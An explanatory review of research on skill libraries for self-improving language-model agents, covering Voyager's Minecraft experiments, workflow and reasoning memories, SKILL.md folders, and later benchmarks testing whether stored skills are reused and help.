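# What game skill-library results imply for real-world self-improving agents

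## What a skill library is, in games and in deployed agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model takes actions as well as writing text. The model reads a description of its situation, picks an action, reads the result and picks again. Ordinary software called the harness gives the model its tools, runs the actions it picks and loads any saved material it needs. The interface is the set of actions open to the agent and the form in which it receives information about its environment. A web agent's interface might consist of "click" and "type" actions and a text outline of the current page.

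By default, such an agent starts every task in the same state. Training fixed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and working on a task does not change them. But if an agent works out on Monday how to export a sales report, the harness can save the procedure and give it to the model on Tuesday. A skill is a saved procedure, in code or written instructions, that an agent can load and follow on a later task. A skill library stores skills between tasks and includes some way of finding the relevant ones. An agent that behaves differently later because of what it stored earlier counts as self-improving, even though the model itself has not changed.

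Most of the research is very recent. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on libraries that change over time, of which two date from 2023 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. Li found the word "skill" used for six different things, namely programs, written lessons, packages of files, records of past runs, bare labels for what an agent can do, and trained add-ons to the model. The last of these changes the model's weights, so it is a different kind of learning.

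### One turn of Voyager's loop

One of the two 2023 papers, *Voyager* by Wang, Xie and colleagues, describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game set in a large, randomly generated landscape. The game sets no fixed goal. Players gather materials and craft tools that let them gather better materials. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, for example, and a stone pickaxe can mine iron. The agent, also called Voyager, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 and explores without human help. It controls the character by writing short JavaScript programs rather than pressing keys. The programs run through Mineflayer, an existing code library for Minecraft bots. Voyager receives the game state as text rather than images, including what the character carries, which blocks and creatures are nearby, the character's health and hunger, and the time of day.

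One pass through the loop is enough to illustrate it, using the task "Craft a wooden pickaxe", which appears several times in the prompts that Wang and colleagues published. In this example, the character has already cut down a few trees and is carrying a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks.

The turn begins with the automatic curriculum, the component that chooses the agent's next practice task according to what it can already do. In Voyager this is a call to GPT-4, with a prompt that gives the overall aim, to "discover as many diverse things as possible", the character's current state, and the lists of tasks it has completed and failed. GPT-4 has to propose one short, specific task that is new but not too hard. For a character with planks, sticks and a table, making a wooden pickaxe is a sensible next step. Early prompts leave out most of the character's state, and details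 such as the health bar and the surrounding terrain are included only after the agent has completed ten or fifteen tasks.

A second call to GPT-4 then writes a program for the task. The model can use eight control functions written for Voyager on top of Mineflayer, such as `mineBlock`, `craftItem`, `placeItem` and `killMob`, and some of Mineflayer's own functions. `craftItem` walks the character to a nearby crafting table, looks up the recipe and carries it out, so a program can make a pickaxe in one line where a human player would need a series of movements and clicks. The model is also told that later programs will reuse its function, so the function should be general and should check what the character is carrying instead of assuming it.

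The harness runs the program and returns two kinds of message. The first is errors from the code interpreter. In one published case, the model tried to craft an "acacia axe", got an error because no such item exists, and changed the line to ask for a wooden axe. The second is progress notes that the control functions post in the game's chat. When a program for making a stone shovel produced the note "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks", the next draft collected the wood first. With the pickaxe, an easy mistake is to call `craftItem` while the crafting table is still in the inventory. The function needs a table on the ground nearby, so the program ends without making a pickaxe.

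A program can run without errors and still fail its task, so after each run another instance of GPT-4 acts as critic. This critic is Voyager's verifier, the part of a system that decides whether a task succeeded and so whether its procedure is worth storing. It receives the task and the character's state after the run, but not the program. In one worked example of such a failure in its prompt, the task was to craft a wooden pickaxe and the inventory shows a table, six planks and four sticks. The right verdict is failure, with advice to use the table, three of the planks and two of the sticks. That advice goes into the prompt for the next draft, along with the errors and chat messages. The model gets four drafts in all. If none passes, the task joins the failed list and the curriculum proposes another, though it may return to the failed task later.

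(Li's survey files Voyager under systems that check skills with unit tests, small programs that compare an output with the expected one. That is a mistake. The designers chose a model as critic precisely so that they would not have to write a success check for every new task.)

Suppose the second draft places the table, calls `craftItem`, and leaves a pickaxe in the inventory. The critic approves, and the harness stores the program. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, first describes what the program does in at most six sentences. Another model converts the description into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings, such as two descriptions of crafting tools, get similar lists. The library files the program under this embedding.

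Later the curriculum proposes mining cobblestone. The harness asks GPT-3.5 for general advice on how to do that, adds any recent messages from the game, turns the combined text into an embedding and fetches the five programs whose descriptions are closest to it. Their code goes into the prompt. One program printed in the paper, `mineCobblestone`, checks the inventory for a wooden pickaxe, calls `craftWoodenPickaxe` if there isn't one, equips the pickaxe, explores until it finds stone and mines eight blocks. The earlier task of crafting a pickaxe is now one line in the new program. Once `mineCobblestone` is stored, larger programs can call it in the same way, and this reuse is the main reason to expect a library to be more useful than its programs would be separately.

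### What deployed agents accumulate

Agents that handle websites, software and office work also keep procedures, in forms that differ more than the shared word "skill" suggests.

Some keep code, much as Voyager does. Li lists several systems from 2025 and 2026 that save Python functions or program snippets, usually after a trial run shows that they work. For a web agent, such a function might take a username and password and perform the clicks and keystrokes needed to log in.

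Others keep a memory bank, a store of written lessons or workflows from past tasks. Its entries advise the agent but do not run as programs. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024; a different Wang from Voyager's) gave an early version for web agents. After each task, a model reads the record of what the agent did and judges whether the agent succeeded. If it did, a model extracts routines that are smaller than the whole task and seem likely to recur. For example, an order for dry cat food yields a workflow for searching a shop, with a placeholder for the product name. Each workflow has a description of its purpose and a series of steps, and each step records what the page looked like, the agent's reasoning and the action taken.

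The agent learns by adding workflows to its memory, while the language model *L* stays the same throughout. At each step, *L* takes the instruction *q*, the memory *M* and the current observation *o*, and returns an action *a*, written *L*(*q*, *M*, *o*) → *a*. When the agent completes a task and the judge approves, the system adds the new workflows *w* to the memory and uses *M* + *w* for the next task. It keeps a separate memory for each website, small enough to go into the prompt whole, so it does not need Voyager's search by embedding. Workflows can also build on one another. In a test on a map site, the agent first acquired a workflow for finding a place by its name, and later extended it into one for finding the place's zip code.

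Agent Workflow Memory stores nothing from failed attempts. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) thought this wasteful, so their system, *ReasoningBank*, learns from failures too. The model that made the attempt also judges whether it succeeded, without access to the right answer. After a success, it is prompted to explain why the approach worked and what might transfer; after a failure, it is prompted to find the cause and write down how to avoid it. It can write up to three items per attempt, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short body of advice. The items are more general than workflows. An item might tell the agent to check that it has seen every page of results before answering, whereas a workflow would list the clicks. When a new task arrives, the harness compares its embedding with those of earlier tasks and adds the items from the most similar ones to the model's instructions.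 New items are simply added to the store. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues kept this step basic to show what the lessons themselves contribute, so the published method has no procedure for merging or removing old items.

Both memory systems are research prototypes that their designers tested on benchmarks, not with paying users. The form that has spread furthest in commercial products is simpler. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced skills as ordinary files and folders that give an agent procedural knowledge. Each folder contains a text file, SKILL.md, that explains how to do a task or work in a domain, and it may also hold scripts and reference material. Anthropic had found that Claude Code, its programming agent, was good at general knowledge work but often did not know the procedures that real business tasks require.

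Developers published thousands of these folders within weeks and wrote software to load them into competing agents. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), published on 22 October, announced that the company was transferring the standard to an industry body it had co-founded with Block and OpenAI under the Linux Foundation. By then more than 70 agent platforms supported the format, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. People had published a million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times. These counts measure how widely the format has spread, but not how often agents open installed skills or whether doing so improves their work.

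A SKILL.md folder also need not come from the agent's own experience. In *Agent Skills*, the foundation's account of the project, Jones presents the format as a way for people to pass on expertise, including how their team does the job, what a good result looks like and how to check for one. Skills that human experts write or select are called curated skills. An agent that loads one may perform better, but it has not improved itself. The format works just as well for skills that agents write, and Li describes several research systems that draft or revise SKILL.md files using evidence from an agent's own runs. Evidence about curated skills does not necessarily apply to agent-written ones, or vice versa.

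### Where the two settings differ

Anyone with a copy of the game can test the pickaxe program by starting a fresh world, calling the function and seeing whether a pickaxe appears. A written lesson can't be tested this directly. A person can read it and find it sensible, but its effect depends on what a model does after reading it, which may vary with the model, the task and the rest of the prompt. Li's comparison of the different kinds of skill similarly describes written heuristics as something people can inspect but can verify only indirectly, through the agent's later performance. SKILL.md folders can contain both kinds of skill, since the instructions are text and any attached scripts are code.

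Text can move between systems, whereas `craftWoodenPickaxe` is useless without Mineflayer. Text also leaves the agent free to depart from the stored steps. Wang and colleagues tried turning their web workflows into functions and ran into trouble with booking flights. When a user types "New York" into an airline's search box, the site often lists nearby airports and waits for a choice. A function that runs a fixed series of actions can't respond to the list, but an agent reading the same workflow as advice can look at the page between steps. Minecraft is unpredictable too, but Voyager's programs can call purpose-built functions to check the state of the world as they run.

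The other large difference is that Voyager practises, while a deployed agent serves requests. No user is waiting for a result, so Voyager's curriculum can leave hard tasks for later and avoid tasks whose outcome would be hard to judge. For example, its prompt lists "Placing 4 torches" as a task to avoid, because the character's status alone would not confirm it, and rules out building and trading tasks altogether. Failure also does little harm, because if the character dies, the harness revives it nearby with all its belongings.

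A deployed agent works on whatever its users send. Ouyang and colleagues reproduce this in their experiments by giving the agent tasks one at a time, without showing it future tasks or telling it whether its last answer was right. Users also send tasks whose success is hard to confirm, and a bad attempt may already have sent an email or changed a customer's record. A company could still let it practice on a copy of the company's website before customers use the agent, and Agent Workflow Memory has a mode that extracts workflows from examples collected in advance. But someone has to build the copy or collect the examples, whereas Minecraft already provides a place to practice.

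### The inference from games

Researchers have taken Voyager apart more thoroughly than most deployed systems, partly because a game is so convenient to experiment on. The standard method is the ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see how much performance falls. It is tempting to carry the findings over, and the reasoning, when someone spells it out, goes like this:

1. In a game, a certain component of the agent mattered: without it, the agent did much worse.
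2. The deployed setting shares the feature of the game that made the component matter.
3. So the component will matter in the deployed setting too.

An ablation can support the first premise but not the second, because it shows that a component mattered, not why. Minecraft's crafting rules nest tasks inside one another, so an agent that wants cobblestone must first have a pickaxe, and a saved pickaxe program is bound to be useful. If a skill library helps because of that nesting, the finding should carry over to office work to the extent that office tasks are nested in the same way, and some surely are more than others. If the library helps because the model doesn't have to write correct Mineflayer code from scratch, the finding should carry over to office tasks with awkward interfaces, and a stronger model might need the library less.

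## What the Minecraft experiments measured

Wang and colleagues tested Voyager in 2023 by giving it 160 prompting rounds in Minecraft and counting the different kinds of item it obtained. Each draft of a program took one round, so a hard task could use several. Every agent in the comparison had three runs.

No other language-model agent could play Minecraft without modification, so the Voyager paper adapted three general methods designed for text tasks. ReAct alternates between reasoning in words and acting. Reflexion adds a step in which the model reflects on what went wrong. AutoGPT splits a large goal into subgoals and works through them. In Minecraft, all three wrote programs, as Voyager does, and were told to "explore the world and get as many items as possible". None of them had a curriculum or a skill library, and they received different kinds of feedback. Reflexion used Voyager's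 critic, while AutoGPT counted a subgoal as complete whenever its program ran without an error.

Voyager obtained an average of 63 different items per run. The paper's appendix lists 63, 58 and 67 items for Voyager's three runs, compared with 11, 22 and 25 for AutoGPT, five in each run for Reflexion, and between two and four for ReAct. The headline figure of 3.3 times as many items is therefore a comparison with AutoGPT, the best of the three baselines. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far.

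### Tools and unseen tasks

A second measure of progress is the number of rounds an agent needs to reach each grade of tool, from wood to diamond. In the table, the number after ± is the spread between runs. ReAct and Reflexion never made a tool.

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 | 94 ± 72 | 135 ± 103 | never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 ± 2 | 9 ± 4 | 29 ± 11 | never |
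| Voyager | 6 ± 2 | 11 ± 2 | 21 ± 7 | 102, in one run of three |

Wang and colleagues report that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than the baselines, stone 8.5 times faster and iron 6.4 times faster. These figures are AutoGPT's round counts divided by Voyager's. The same division for Voyager without its library gives roughly 13, 10 and 5, so most of the advantage over AutoGPT does not come from stored skills. The library first shows an advantage at iron tools, which took 21 rounds with it and 29 without, but with three runs on each side and spreads of 7 and 11 rounds, that gap could easily be chance. Voyager reached diamond tools in one of three runs with the library and none of three without it.

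(AutoGPT's row needs some caution too. The table has it making iron tools in all three runs, yet its item list for the first exploration run contains no tools of any kind. Either these were separate runs or one of the records is wrong.)

In a second test, Wang and colleagues checked whether a finished library helps with new tasks. They put the agent in a fresh world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had not seen, with three attempts at each and a limit of 50 rounds. For both Voyager and AutoGPT, GPT-4 broke each task into subgoals, which replaced the curriculum. The table gives the average number of rounds, with the number of successful attempts in brackets.

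| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | (0/3) | (0/3) | (0/3) | (0/3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | (0/3) | 30 (2/3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2/3) | 30 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) |
| Voyager | 19 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) |

Voyager succeeded in eleven of twelve attempts without a skill library and in all twelve with one. It also needed between a fifth and a half fewer rounds with the library, so the library helped mostly by making it faster.

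The two middle rows are more surprising. AutoGPT went from no successes to four when given the library, which Wang and colleagues point to as a sign that other agents can simply plug it in. But Voyager without a library did far better than AutoGPT with a full one. Both agents had subgoals from GPT-4, the state of the game, progress notes and error messages. Among the components the paper lists, the only other difference is the critic, which checks whether each subgoal has been met. Without it, AutoGPT can mark a pickaxe subgoal as done and move on without having made the pickaxe. Reflexion had the critic but no subgoals, and it failed all twelve attempts. So in this test the agent seems to have needed both a sensible breakdown of the task and a check on each step. But the test compared whole agents, and their prompts may have differed in other ways that mattered.

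### What the ablations removed

Wang and colleagues also ran ablations on Voyager, again counting items. The table shows how they made each change, because that affects what the result means.

| Change | How they made it | Effect on the number of different items |
|---|---|---|
| Random curriculum | The next task is an item drawn at random from 101 that Voyager had obtained | Down 93% |
| Weaker model | GPT-3.5 writes the programs, while GPT-4 still proposes and judges tasks | Down about 82% |
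| No critic | Every task gets four drafts, with no verdict on any of them | Down 73% |
| Hand-written curriculum | Ten fixed steps, from collecting wood to mining a diamond | Lower than with the automatic curriculum |
| No library | The model never sees earlier programs | Similar at first, then a plateau |

(The 82% is a conversion. The paper's own figure is that GPT-4 obtained 5.7 times as many items as GPT-3.5.)

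If the baseline is 63 items, a random curriculum leaves four or five, about as many as Reflexion found, and removing the critic leaves about 17, close to AutoGPT's average of 19. Both changes eliminated most of the agent's discoveries. Removing the library had a smaller effect that appeared later, when progress plateaued. This fits the tool table, where the agent without a library kept up until iron tools. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the loss of reuse, which matters more as tasks get harder.

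The 93% drop shows that an agent does very badly when its tasks come in an impossible order, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's order is better than any other reasonable one. A random curriculum is about as bad as a curriculum can be, since an agent with no materials might get the task of making a diamond sword. The hand-written curriculum is a closer test of GPT-4's order, but its ten steps lead straight to a diamond while the score counts different items, so an agent that followed them perfectly would still not score high.

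The 73% loss from removing the critic also combines two effects. Without a critic, every task takes exactly four rounds, so 160 rounds cover at most 40 tasks. With a critic, an easy task can end after one round and leave the other three for new tasks. Some of the loss therefore comes from wasted rounds, and Wang and colleagues describe the critic as the mechanism for deciding when to move on and when to try again. The critic also keeps faulty programs out of the library, but this ablation doesn't measure that effect separately. That effect may matter more for a deployed agent that keeps its library for months.

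The scoring probably also understates the library's contribution. Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) note in *SPEEDRUNBENCH* that Minecraft is the main setting where researchers score an agent on how much it acquires, while most game benchmarks measure progress towards finishing the game. Making the same pickaxe again adds nothing to Voyager's score, however efficiently the agent does it. The curriculum, by contrast, is prompted to seek diverse discoveries, which are almost exactly what the score counts. Under the same scoring, an office agent that filed the same expense report correctly every month would get credit only for the first one.

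These results also come from one game and one main model, whose training data included text about the game. *Lomekwi* (2026) notes that GPT-4 already had the information that zombies drop rotten flesh, which a new player would have to discover.

### The same game with newer models

*Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) reran Voyager's published code with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, using six runs instead of three. Voyager made iron tools in all six runs, after 34 rounds on average, and diamond tools in two, after about 99. Its single diamond success in 2023 was therefore not a fluke, but it still failed to make diamond tools in four of the six runs.

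When the experiment was repeated with another model, Voyager took 13 more rounds to make iron tools than the 2023 agent, and was slower than even the 2023 agent without its library. The difference between the two experiments was therefore larger than the library's effect in the original ablation. With a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, Voyager made iron tools in only four of six runs and averaged 60 rounds in those four.

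Shi and colleagues tested their own agent, PSN, which also stores programs that can call one another. When a task fails, PSN traces the failure through the chain of programs and patches the ones at fault. With this repair step, PSN made diamond tools in all six runs, after 35 rounds on average. Without it, PSN made no diamond tools in any of three runs, even though it still had a library and reached iron almost as fast (25 rounds instead of 22). The pattern resembles Voyager's plateau, with early tasks hardly affected and the hardest ones out of reach. But here the agent lost only the ability to repair its stored programs, which suggests that a library whose programs are never repaired may not be enough for long chains of tasks.

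*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added components one or two at a time instead of removing them. The benchmark covers twelve commercial video games, including Minecraft, where the agent has to craft particular items. GPT-4o scored 0 out of 100 there with no added components, 13 with a planning step, 50 with a step for reflecting on its last action, and 50 with both. Adding a skill library and a way to look up game knowledge raised the score to 71. Reflection, the closest thing in this agent to Voyager's critic, made the biggest difference. Because the library and the lookup were added together, their separate contributions to the last 21 points are unknown.

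This kind of bundling is common. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes ASPIRE, a system that writes programs for robots. Its success rate rose from 14% to 62% when its developers added a skill library together with an engine that records attempts and re-runs repaired programs, so we can also infer little from that result about the library alone.

### Libraries in other games

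Minecraft is the only one of Orak's twelve games in which the default agent has a skill library. Park and colleagues tested reflection and planning in the other games, and their relative importance varied by game. In the farming game *Stardew Valley*, reflection alone cut GPT-4o's score from 35 to 16, planning alone raised it to 55, and the two together raised it to 81. In the courtroom game *Ace Attorney*, reflection alone raised the score from 50 to 85, but adding planning lowered it to 53. In *Darkest Dungeon*, the agent did best with neither. Some of these averages come from as few as three runs and vary a lot, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that one ranking of components holds across games.

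The clearest figures on libraries themselves come from ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household chores such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. In *Skill1* (2026), removing the library lowered success from 97.5% to 80.9%, the largest drop from removing any component in that study. Success fell by more than 28 points on heating an object and on handling two objects, chores that require the agent to combine several smaller procedures. This fits the idea that libraries help because tasks contain smaller tasks.

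*Skill-V* (2026) reports a success rate of 89.0% in ALFWorld with a starting library and 95.3% after the library had grown and been revised. Removing the model that judges whether a stored skill suits the current situation lowered success to 89.1%, erasing nearly all of the gain. Both systems also train the model's weights, so their results don't transfer directly to agents that change only what they store.

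*Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests SpeedRunner, an agent that writes programs after studying records of its past attempts, without changing the model's weights. In BabyAI, a small grid world where the agent follows instructions such as picking up one object and then going to another, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded about 67% of the time without stored programs and almost always with SpeedRunner's. With the programs, it also produced about an eighth as much text per task. Across the three environments tested, lower running cost was the most consistent benefit, and higher success depended on how much behaviour the tasks had in common. In Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft with 22 achievements to unlock, every method finished below 30%. These results are close to the reading of Voyager in which the library mainly makes the agent faster, although in BabyAI it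 also raised the success rate substantially.

*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a case where executable skills mattered less. On a series of tasks that mix text and images, the agent's average score was 63.1 when it could not update its skills and 62.3 when it could not update its written memory. The paper attributes this to the tasks depending less on long executable skills than Minecraft does. A gap of less than one point is weak evidence for that explanation, but the explanation is plausible.

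### Verifiers in other environments

Later experiments isolate the effect of keeping bad skills out of the library, which Voyager's ablation did not separate from other effects. Huang and colleagues used an existing system called ASI, which normally tests a new program by solving the task again with it before storing it. They first removed this check, because many real tasks can't be repeated, and then restored it. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, restoring the check raised average success, especially early in training, because it caught broken programs before they spoiled later attempts.

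*Skill2Real* (2026) provides the best numbers, although it uses a robot simulator rather than a game. Its success rate on 90 manipulation tasks rises from 14.2% to 62.0% once its library has developed. Without the verifier, which diagnoses what happened in each attempt, the rate reaches 38.0%. Without a separate gate that requires evidence before a change enters the library, it reaches 40.0%. Removing either one eliminates about half of the improvement.

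The second test used frozen copies of each library on other tasks, without the verifier or the gate. The success rate was 56.3% with the full version's library, 39.0% with the library built without a verifier, and 43.0% with the one built without a gate. Since the checks were absent from this test, the difference must come from what each library contained. However, the verifier had access to simulator information that was hidden from the agent. A verifier limited to what the agent can observe might help less, and deployed agents will often have only that kind.

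The advantage is smaller in *OpenSkill* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Social Maze, a set of social-reasoning puzzles. With neither a verifier nor outside information, the agent scored 74.5%. A verifier that wrote its own tests raised this to 80.8%, and looking up outside knowledge raised it to 80.6%. Both help, but nothing here suggests that the agent needs a verifier to make any progress. An agent that already scores 74.5% has much less room to improve than a Minecraft agent that starts with no items.

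### How much of the ranking held

Later results still support the importance of the model itself. In Voyager, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 for writing code reduced performance more than removing the critic. Park and colleagues ran their Minecraft agent, library included, with eight open models from 2024, and all eight scored zero. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that writes its own skills, memories and instructions, and that began two Pokémon games with no stored memories or hand-made tools. According to a summary in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), this agent closed most of the gap to a version that experts had built by hand, but with a weak model, Flash-Lite, it stalled below 20%. The same summary reports that a software agent that creates its own tools as it works performed 68% worse when it tried to improve itself with the small model GPT-5-Nano. A model apparently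 has to be fairly capable before the other components make much difference, though newer small models reach that level more easily, as Qwen3-Coder-Next did in some of its Voyager runs.

Verifiers also remained important, with effects ranging from a few points to half of all improvement. The library's importance is less settled. Its effect was modest in Voyager and large in ALFWorld's multi-step chores, and seems to depend on how much the tasks have in common and how well the agent picks the right skill.

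Later work has tested the curriculum less than any other component. ALFWorld, BabyAI and ScienceWorld set the agent's tasks for it, so there is no curriculum to remove. Huang and colleagues ran Voyager only in Crafter because the goal changes every episode in their other two environments, which would leave a curriculum no fixed goal to prepare the agent for. The evidence for the biggest effect in the original paper, the 93% drop, therefore still comes from Minecraft and from a comparison with tasks drawn at random.

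## Whether accumulated skills are reused and whether they help

When researchers report that an agent's skill library works, they may mean that the agent stores skills, retrieves them on later tasks, follows them, or gets better results because of them. Each can happen without the next. An agent that saved a procedure for exporting a sales report may fail to find it the next time. It may read the procedure but click through the menus its own way. Or it may follow every step and produce the same report it would have produced without the procedure.

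Each claim needs its own measurement.

| Claim | How researchers check it |
|---|---|
| The agent stores skills | Count the entries in the library |
| It retrieves them | Count the later tasks on which a stored skill reaches the model's prompt or the agent opens the skill's file |
| It follows them | Search its programs for calls to stored functions, or its answers for text from stored entries |
| They improve its results | Run the same agent without the library, on the same budget |

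A skill library adds something when an agent reuses an entry on a second task. A procedure used only for the task it was written for is just a plan. Voyager's library ablation tests whether the library improved results, but the number of skills stored doesn't show how often later programs called earlier ones.

### Two mathematics libraries with hardly any reuse

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) looked for reuse in two systems that solve mathematics problems. Both systems were built to accumulate reusable tools, and their designers had reported higher accuracy.

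LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs, which the program Isabelle checks. One part of the system attempts the problems. Another part proves lemmas, small results that might help with a larger proof, and adds them to a shared library. In its published evaluation, the system learned more than 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them, about 6%, were included in the prompt for an attempt that solved a problem, and only one appeared word for word in the solutions to two problems. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also counted lemmas that kept their name but not their exact wording, they found six that appeared in two solutions and none that appeared in three.

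The library could still have helped indirectly, such as by giving the model good examples to imitate. A test of this possibility gave each problem its own library, so nothing learned on one problem could help with another. Over two trials on 12 problems, this version solved only one problem fewer than the original. Twelve problems are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but a large one looks unlikely.

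The other system, TroVE, writes Python programs to answer word problems. It generates 15 candidate programs for each question and takes the most common answer. Five candidates don't use the library, five define a new helper function and five import a stored one. After 3,201 questions, TroVE's libraries held 15 functions. Correct solutions reused only two of them, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then replaced the five importing candidates with ordinary ones, keeping the total at 15. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, including from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory. They concluded that TroVE's gains came from taking a majority vote over many attempts.

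They also suspect that the problems left little to reuse. The problems are varied, and Python's standard libraries already contain many of the parts they share. Minecraft is close to the opposite case, because its recipes build on one another and there is no ready-made program for crafting a pickaxe. The mathematics results therefore show that a large library and a rising score are poor evidence of reuse, but not that agents are incapable of it.

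A follow-up by the same researchers, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, ran LEGO-Prover with newer models and looked for "soft" reuse, in which the model borrows from a lemma and edits it. They scored how far a proof departs from a lemma as

*d* = (words deleted + words replaced) / (words in the lemma),

where the count is the smallest number of changes that makes the lemma fit inside the proof. Extra words in the proof cost nothing, so a lemma that appears intact scores 0. As a control, they scored lemmas that the system had stored but never retrieved.

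The models used the lemmas they retrieved. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 solutions contained a retrieved lemma word for word, and retrieved lemmas resembled individual proofs more closely than the control lemmas did. But no lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that retrieved lemmas were no more likely than the controls to resemble at least two proofs. The lemmas were apparently too specific to help with more than one problem.

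The follow-up also casts doubt on the gain itself. On a fifth of the test problems, with 50 attempts each, GPT-4o solved 29.3% with LEGO-Prover and 23.1% with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method without a library. But a LEGO-Prover attempt uses about six times as much computation, partly because the system keeps working on its lemmas in the background. With equal computation, the scores were 23.8% and 23.1%. With GPT-4o-mini on the full test set, LEGO-Prover solved 25.8% and Draft-Sketch-Prove 35.9%, even before adjusting for computation. Any system that uses extra computation to build a library can appear to be learning when its gains come only from the extra computation. This is less of a problem for Voyager's ablation, since both versions had the same 160 prompting rounds.

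### Skills from experts and skills written in advance

The evidence on SKILL.md folders starts with a much more favourable result. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 87 tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, most of which would take a specialist between one and four hours. Each task comes with curated skills and an automatic test of the result. Li and colleagues tested 18 model-harness combinations with and without the skills, three times on every task.

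The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. One task is to analyze hedge funds' holdings from their filings with the US financial regulator. No combination completed it without a skill, but agents passed 68.5% of the time with one that explains where to find the filings, how they are laid out and how to compare quarters.

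Li and colleagues also report the gain as a share of the room for improvement. If *p*₀ is the pass rate without skills and *p*₁ the rate with them, the normalised gain is

*g* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀).

Averaged over the combinations, it comes to 25.5%, so the skills closed about a quarter of the distance to a perfect score.

Most users should expect a smaller gain than this. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raises the average. The benchmark also used skills from the top quarter by quality, which averaged 10.1 on a 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. It did not compare skills with irrelevant text of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the procedures themselves.

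For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also tested skills that the agent wrote for itself. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote skill folders, having been instructed not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those folders.

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
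| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, a worse result than in an earlier version of the benchmark. *SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) cites that version as showing no measurable gain from such skills.

Bad advice is only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues read a sample of runs with extreme results, and in 10 of the 12 from Codex and Gemini, the agent never opened or mentioned the folders, so their contents couldn't have misled it. The folders may have done more harm in runs outside the sample, but some of the 11-point deficit for these two combinations probably comes from another difference between the set-ups.

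In Claude Code, the writing and solving sessions shared one workspace, and on one task writing the skills used up the run before the solver produced anything. On another, the agent did open its skill folder, which wrongly stated that a 3D scan used millimetres, and its answer was off by a factor of a thousand. The expert skill warns against this assumption, although the maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too. In the clearest success for a self-written skill, the folder listed the faults in that task's web page and every label the test would check, so this was not really reuse either.

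The model also wrote these skills before it had solved the task, so they recorded what it expected to work, whereas Voyager stores only programs that have passed its critic. SkillsBench is a good reason not to ask a model for a skill folder on a task it has never tried, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent that saves a procedure it has just carried out successfully.

### Searching 34,000 public skills

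Even the result for curated skills rests on the assumption that someone has given the agent the right folder. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) removed that assumption in stages. They gathered 34,198 public skills and tested three models on 84 of the SkillsBench tasks. In the table, the number in brackets is the share of runs in which the agent opened at least one skill.

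| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, and the agent decides | 51.2% (62%) | 38.9% (86%) | 31.6% (74%) |
| Agent searches a collection that includes the curated skills | 40.1% (44%) | 33.5% (70%) | 26.7% (66%) |
| Agent searches public skills only | 38.4% (16%) | 19.8% (38%) | 19.7% (55%) |
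| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude's advantage over having no skills shrinks from 20 points to 3. Some of this loss occurs even when the agent doesn't have to search for skills. When Liu and colleagues added irrelevant skills alongside the curated ones, Claude's pass rate fell from 51.2% to 43.5%, and the share of runs in which it loaded every curated skill fell from 49% to 31%. Having to search adds to the loss. Even the best search method, which let the agent reword its query and inspect the results, placed only about two thirds of the curated skills in the top five.

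The table also shows why loading a skill and benefiting from it need separate measurements. Qwen gained almost ten points when instructed to load every skill, so it had been leaving useful ones unopened. Kimi already opened skills in 86% of runs and the instruction didn't help it, so it more likely had trouble applying what it read.

With public skills only, Kimi and Qwen scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower than with no skills. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models. That may well happen, but differences this small could be due to chance with three runs on each of 84 tasks.

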